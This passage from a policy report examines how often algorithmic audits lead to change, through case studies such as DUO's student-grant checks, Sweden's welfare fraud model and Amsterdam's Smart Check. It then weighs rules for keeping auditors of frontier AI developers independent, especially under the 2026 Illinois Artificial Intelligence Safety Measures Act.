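Such a comparison is harder to repeat on a system that changes constantly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to rerun earlier audits of the app's recommendations. The results had changed considerably, and some depended on how the researchers measured similarity between videos. A platform may therefore look better a year after an audit for reasons unrelated to the audit.

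### How often audits lead to change

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of audits across the whole field. They collected 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022 by reading the proceedings of some conferences and searching larger collections for keywords such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They also picked prominent auditors from among newsrooms, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and government bodies, and read their reports and websites.

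They counted an effect if an audit led directly to a change in the system, the organisation or the rules around it, and even press coverage of a neglected harm could qualify. Despite this broad definition, they concluded that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that concrete effects such as a redesign, a recall or a new policy were fairly uncommon.

Academic audits often had no clear effect, and in many of them the researchers did not ask for one. Of the abstracts of studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned bias in some form but only 14% mentioned accountability. Journalists had the most effect. Their investigations contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing, and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaign groups also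 won changes, often in court. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to disabled people's benefits.

The effects of consultancies' work were mostly unclear or unstated, partly because the study's method can't detect repairs that a company makes quietly after a confidential audit. Birhane and colleagues chose the newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, for their prominence, so the study compares some of the best-known journalism with private work that is almost entirely out of public view. It gives no success rate for any group.

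*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) is more hopeful about the same research, saying that audits outside universities often result in significant sanctions and changes. Its example is the £12.7 million fine that Britain's Information Commissioner imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. Both readings could be right if regulators' audits often have consequences and academic audits seldom do, but few auditors have a regulator's power to fine a company.

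### Checks on Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the government's student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to decide whom to investigate. The score depended on a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Inspectors then visited homes and sometimes relied on a brief conversation with the neighbours.

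The score did not include ethnic background. But students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents, according to official data that the education ministry cited in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. The distance rule therefore selected more of them for checks.

In 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico, the broadcast youth service NOSop3 and the newspaper Trouw revealed the pattern. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*, 97% of the students in court cases about the checks had a migration background, and DUO had lost a quarter of those cases. Nobody had acted on earlier warnings about the checks.

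The Dutch government then commissioned a review from PwC, whose Australian firm had never delivered its report on Robodebt. In this review, which was published, PwC considered it likely that inspectors had checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many migrant residents more often than even the risk score would justify. The education minister concluded from PwC's work that the checks had been indirectly discriminatory, and the government apologised. Its formal response, *kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, was issued in March 2024 and contains the minister's conclusion.

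A second commissioned review, by the non-profit Algorithm Audit, used figures on students' backgrounds from the national statistics office, which the journalists had lacked. Earlier work had inferred those backgrounds from surnames and other estimates. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that students of non-European descent received more home visits even when their risk scores were low. The bias therefore came from the staff's choices as well as the score.

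In November 2024 the government decided to refund every fine and reclaimed grant, which affected about 10,000 people. Delta's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* puts the cost at €61 million, including €14 million to carry out the refunds. DUO began paying the refunds in September 2025.

In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the state was also liable for damages, and offered:

- €2,000 to each of the roughly 10,000 students whom DUO had fined or ordered to repay a grant;
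- €500 to each of about 12,000 others who had received a home visit without financial consequences;
- an individual assessment for anyone who thought their losses were greater.

This second scheme will cost €80 million, half of it for administration, and may run until 2030. Together the two schemes come to €141 million, including €54 million to administer them.

The compensation offer also covers students who had lied about where they lived, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. The MP Boomsma objected in a parliamentary motion, *Alleen schadevergoeding voor wie onterecht als fraudeur is aangemerkt*, that this rewarded fraud, and asked for damages only for people wrongly accused. In June 2026 a state commission on racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether, citing DUO among its examples (Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026)).

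The DUO case shows that an audit commissioned by the system's owner can confirm serious harm and help bring redress. It is weaker evidence that such an audit would have happened without press coverage. By the time PwC started, the central accusation was public, and a report that ignored it would have been hard to defend. The minister, unlike DUO's managers, answered to parliament and could apologise for an agency he did not run day to day.

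### An early warning in Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud among parents claiming an allowance for time off work to care for sick children. In 2018 the Inspectorate for Social Security, an independent government body that supervises the agency, reported that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned the inspectorate's analysis, according to Lighthouse Reports.

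Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet began asking for information in October 2021. Over three years, the agency and other authorities refused nearly all of their dozens of requests, and the reporters went to court twice. They finally obtained data on thousands of applicants, the same data the agency had refused to release, from the inspectorate, which had kept the dataset behind its 2018 report.

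In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024) reported that the model had discriminated against women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. The data came from the earlier inspection, so the analysis could not show how the model was treating people in 2024. But it supported the inspectorate's conclusion, which the agency had dismissed six years earlier.

The investigation prompted Sweden's data protection authority to take up the case in June 2025. The welfare agency then stopped using the model, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports. The inspectorate was independent and had the data, but its finding alone did not persuade the agency to stop. That took added pressure from publicity and from a regulator with legal powers over personal data. Without the inspectorate's dataset, though, the reporters would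 have had little to analyse.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam dropped a welfare algorithm after running its own tests. The city wanted a fairer way to decide which benefit applications to investigate further. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each application and sent the applications it flagged to an employee. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city analysed the model for bias, including by age, nationality and country of birth, and promised to decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

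The pilot ran from April to August 2023. The city's evaluation, as summarised by openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. But the bias analysis could not establish whether the model was discriminating.

Press accounts are less favourable. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a technology speaker, says the model first unfairly flagged migrants and men, then Dutch nationals and women after the city corrected for this. According to Fast Feed's summary of *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, MIT Technology Review, 2025), the city abandoned the model because of bias and doubts about whether such checks were proportionate. The accounts may differ because a short pilot can show a worrying pattern with too few cases to rule out chance.

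Several things made it easier for Amsterdam to stop. The model was still a pilot, so the city could go back to its old method without refunding anyone. Officials had said in advance that they would judge the results, and earlier Dutch scandals over welfare algorithms gave them good reason to fear another scandal. Few owners test their own systems this way. France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

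### Does independence cost influence?

One view is that the more independent an auditor is, the less influence it has. An auditor close to the owner can talk to the people who run the system and get it changed, but may be reluctant to criticise them. An outsider can criticise freely, but the owner can ignore the criticism. Birhane and colleagues describe both problems, and two of the cases above fit this view well. Amsterdam acted on its own doubtful results, while the Swedish agency disregarded an independent inspectorate.

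An auditor's closeness to a system's owner does not always predict whether the owner acts on the findings. Gender Shades had no relationship with the three companies whose systems it tested, and all three released better versions within seven months. Rotterdam accepted every recommendation from its audit office and paused its fraud model the same year. In Australia, PwC worked alongside the department's staff, but Robodebt continued for more than two years after the firm's review. Facebook commissioned its civil rights audit and still declined some of the changes its auditors wanted.

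Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's purpose, target, scope and communication can matter more than whether the auditor is an insider. Audits had more effect when the auditors named a specific system and asked for a specific change. How much the organization would lose by making the change probably matters too. Microsoft could improve its software and sell a better product, whereas the Swedish agency would have had to give up a tool it relied on and admit that it had treated people unfairly.

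Independence may delay an audit more often than it reduces the audit's influence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) warns that when external auditors examine a system only after its release, harm can spread before anyone fixes it. DUO's checks ran for 11 years before journalists exposed them, while Amsterdam's pilot lasted about five months. An owner can test a system before anyone depends on it, but outsiders usually have to wait until it has produced records or harmed people. Early access helps only if the owner chooses to look for problems, and DUO had ignored warnings that it could have investigated years earlier.

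## Rules meant to keep auditors independent

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audits start in 2028, and the developers will choose and pay the auditors, which puts pressure on the auditors. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many rules to protect them from it, but the Illinois law includes only a few.

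### What Illinois requires

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and belong to a group with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

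Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit whether it has met its duties on the framework and related disclosures. The final text of the Act limits this audit to one section. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

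The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. Its report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

Because each developer writes its own framework, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed weak rules, as it could under the White House accord. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation (0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered) and $3 million for later ones. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

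Proposals to protect auditors' independence draw on ten main rules. Illinois has fully adopted one:

| Rule | In the Act? | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by a third party or by lot | No | The developer chooses the auditor |
| Fees from a pooled levy | No | The developer pays; a levy covers only the state's own costs |
| Fixed terms | No | The developer hires an auditor each year and may change firms |
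| Limits on consulting work | Unclear | A ban on any "financial interest", which the Act does not define |
| Bans on equity and success fees | Yes | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay may not depend on results |
| Cooling-off periods | No | The report discloses conflicts of interest |
| Back-checks | No | The report describes the audit's methods |
| Oversight board for auditors | No | Auditors must be competent, but no body checks this |
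| Duty to report to the regulator | Partly | The developer, not the auditor, sends officials a redacted report |
| Protected publication | Partly | The developer must publish the report but makes the redactions |

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

If a regulator or a lottery assigns the auditor, a company cannot choose a lenient one. With a lottery, a harsh report also has no effect on the auditor's next assignment. In the simple model of an auditor's incentives, this reduces q, the chance that bad news loses the client, to almost zero. But frontier AI has few interchangeable auditors, unlike the Gujarat audit market, so the company may get one that does not understand its systems.

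Under a pooled levy, companies pay into a fund that pays auditors at set rates, so a company can't bargain over the fee. This need not cost more overall, since five developers that each paid in $4 million could buy the same audits as if they had spent the money separately. The bill is harder to divide fairly, because equal payments would make a developer with one model subsidise a rival with ten. Illinois already charges large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running the Act, and could extend that mechanism to audit fees.

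Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying the auditor from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, regulators' funds and business customers, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. In January 2026 they called for progress on new payment models by the end of the year. Since then, the Illinois Act and Anthropic's agreement with Accenture have both kept the practice of developers paying auditors directly.

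Insurers have some reason to pay for accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they care mainly about the losses they have agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one. It therefore has little reason to pay for a close study of the worst outcomes, which are the focus of the Illinois Act.

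A fixed term that the client cannot renew makes it safer for the auditor to report bad news, but gives the auditor and the client's staff more time to grow close. The client could also be stuck with a poor auditor.

Changing auditors regularly limits how close they get to the company they audit, but it also loses what they have learned about it. Raji and colleagues call the evidence mixed. One study they cite found few benefits from replacing the lead partner on a financial audit. Companies did correct their past accounts more often in the first two years after the change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old errors. In Illinois, a developer that dislikes one report can hire a different firm for the next, as X did in Europe.

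### Other ties to the developer

Limits on consulting reduce V, the value of the client to the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who had shown interest in buying other services from them later. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they sold other services to the executives' companies. But another study found that the chance to sell more services did not affect the quality of independent reports for takeover targets.

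A strict limit on auditors' other business with developers would exclude many large firms, because they already advise AI companies or use their products. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter called for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It came out on the day Anthropic named Accenture, the largest user of its programming tool, as an embedded evaluator.

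It is uncertain whether Illinois would allow such an arrangement. The Act bans a "financial interest" between the two sides but expressly permits the developer to pay for the audit. A court could read the ban as covering a large consulting contract, or as covering only shares and similar stakes. New York City's rules use a similar phrase, and an auditor there can earn most of its income from one vendor.

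Equity gives an auditor a personal reason to avoid reporting bad news. If a lead auditor owns $500,000 of a developer's shares and expects a critical report to cut their value by 10%, reporting honestly would cost that person $50,000. A success fee creates the same incentive more directly. Banning success fees has few drawbacks, but auditors would still have a reason to please the developer if they hoped for another contract.

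A ban on equity is harder to apply, because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may own private-company shares that they cannot sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. The Illinois ban applies clearly to the audit organisation but less clearly to an employee's personal shares, which the audit report would at least have to disclose as a conflict.

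Cooling-off periods limit the influence of future employers and former colleagues. A rule could require a year's gap between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order, but this would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. Illinois requires no gap, so a developer could offer the lead auditor a job the day after receiving the report.

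### Checks on the auditor's work

Back-checks raise p, the chance that a false pass is discovered. They require a second team and a second round of access, and may do little to deter false passes when there are few audits. Suppose five developers are each audited once a year, and a second team repeats one of the five audits at random and would catch a false pass 80% of the time. An auditor who issues a false pass then has a 16% chance of being caught, below the 19% needed to make honesty the better choice in the earlier example.

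Repeating a few tests from every audit would put all the auditors at some risk, probably for less money. The Illinois Act may make this difficult because it lets a developer restrict, for security reasons, what auditors copy, write down or take away. A second team might not be able to see what the first one relied on.

An oversight board would check auditors regularly and punish bad work. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI audits, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It could set standards, discipline auditors, and decide whether they must rotate or stop selling other services.

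Two findings they cite support the idea. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those it could not, which were mostly abroad. Its inspections also appeared to drive weaker auditors out of the market. But the audited companies still choose and pay their auditors, so a board like this adds scrutiny without removing the conflict of interest.

Brundage and colleagues want a board with the power to accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It would also look for measures of audit quality that are hard to game. One of their suggestions is to have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, so the board could also run the back-checks.

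Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences, which can reduce the supply of auditors without clearly improving quality. They want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups. They also warn that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes, but standards that are too loose leave room for disagreement. In one study they cite, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

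Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but has no board to define them. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Until someone writes such criteria, the developer and its auditor will largely decide the standard between themselves.

### Who receives the findings

If auditors must report serious problems directly to a regulator, the company cannot suppress those findings. An auditor can also refuse a client's request to keep quiet by pointing out that silence would break the law. The duty raises r, the chance of a fine, in the owner's decision whether to repair a fault. But staff may tell an auditor less if they expect the regulator to hear it.

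In Illinois, the developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that copy too. An auditor who finds an urgent danger has no duty under the Act to tell anyone outside the company.

Protected publication means that the company cannot block or rewrite a report, or punish the auditor for releasing it. The company gives up some privacy, and a careless report could reveal how to misuse a model. Illinois allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. The auditor has no explicit right to object publicly. METR has that right at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement, which is stronger than the law in this respect.

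The developer also writes the public summary in Illinois. It could present a narrow audit as a broad endorsement, much as HireVue did, but readers could compare the summary with the redacted report. The Act also bans materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues point out that a small auditor could face liability far greater than its fee, so it may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose a legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The safe harbour has to be narrow, because a broad exemption would also protect careless work.

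### Assurance levels, licences and certificates

Rules on independence do not establish how much an auditor was able to verify. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels, which range from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides to a highest level where they can rule out significant deception by it.

The paper recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second level requires more confidential information and a broader look at the organisation. The third and fourth are not yet technically possible. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. The levels would still help readers, because it is harder to overstate how thorough an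 audit was when the report gives its level.

Other proposals would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify models against particular claims or requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology distinguishes these proposals from plans for a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. Under a licensing system, a public authority would decide which organisations could issue certificates and would be able to withdraw their licences for poor work.

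Licensing would give some protection against incompetent verifiers. But if developers could choose among several licensed organisations, the lenient ones might win more business, as New York garages did by passing cars. Some plans would also limit developers' legal liability in return for an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

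ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. These firms check an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier is competent and impartial, a check that Illinois lacks. However, the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and a certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

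Anthropic's proposals put more weight on what happens after testing. In June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Its chief executive went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, governments could also block risky training.

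Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That could give evaluators two or three times as long as METR had with GPT-5. A law would also stop a company from sending all its evaluators away, but it would protect any single evaluator less if the company could choose a replacement.

Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its own law, but only if the federal requirements, including those on audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal law that required only internal reviews would not qualify.

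### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so demand may grow quickly.

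The shortage of experts is a stronger argument against some rules than others. If five developers each needed a team of 20, the audits would occupy 100 people, which is demanding but possible. Cooling-off periods and bans on equity would exclude some of the few people available. An oversight board or a duty to report to the regulator would exclude nobody, although a board would need some experts too.

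Having few clients can also weaken an auditor's independence. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. Even if all its clients paid equally, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, which a firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly do. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they examine.

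Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, since they already have many of the technical skills. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and wants new evaluators to receive public money through grants and competitions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questions whether a private market is needed, because there are only about five frontier laboratories and a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Government auditors would not depend on the company's fees, but the American government's testing centre is small and has had trouble keeping a director.

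### Security and cost

A company's model weights may be worth billions of dollars, and every additional person with access could steal or leak them. But as Casper and colleagues argued, evaluators can work without taking a copy. Raji and colleagues note that when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests facial-recognition software, companies run their models through a controlled connection. Illinois allows developers to require auditors to work on the premises. These arrangements address the risk of theft well, although a company could misuse security rules to hide an embarrassing document.

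The argument that audits cost too much is weak for the companies that Illinois covers. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spent an average of $2.2 million on the financial reporting rules that followed Enron. An AI audit at that price would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.44% of that revenue. The same bill could ruin a start-up that sells a hiring tool. The revenue limit protects small firms, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that had trained a dangerous model and not yet sold anything.

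### Capture of whoever appoints

A regulator that assigns auditors can also come under pressure. The industry might lobby it to choose friendly auditors, or a government might want good results for its own companies. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs Anthropic, which can afford compliance costs that some rivals cannot. But the plan would also let a government block Anthropic's training runs.

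A lottery limits the appointer's influence on each case, but someone still has to decide which firms are eligible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove the oversight board's members, that many members come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that the board have several sources of money. Such a board would be harder for any one government or industry to control, but it would probably be slower to agree on standards. The alternative is to let the developer choose its auditor, though it has a direct interest in every result.

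### Whether disclosure is enough

Some people argue that auditors should disclose their conflicts and let readers judge. Disclosure is inexpensive and keeps experts available when there are few of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, combines disclosure with limited prohibitions.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 misses too much. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't remove the fear of losing access to future models. The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical evaluator whose sister offers him a job at the company he is examining. The example shows what the rules would permit, but it isn't evidence that any evaluator has changed a finding.

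An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), described ties between the Forum's members and the industry. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A reader who knows this still can't tell how much to discount Guidelight's findings, if at all.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. These advisers inflated their advice further when their conflict was disclosed, and the estimators did not discount it enough. The experiment did not involve professional auditors, who have reputations to protect.

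Disclosure therefore makes most sense for ties, such as a specialist's former job, where a ban would do more harm than good. It is a poor substitute for rules on appointing and dismissing auditors. It is already public knowledge that an Illinois developer will choose its own auditor, and that knowledge does not make it safer for the auditor to report bad news.
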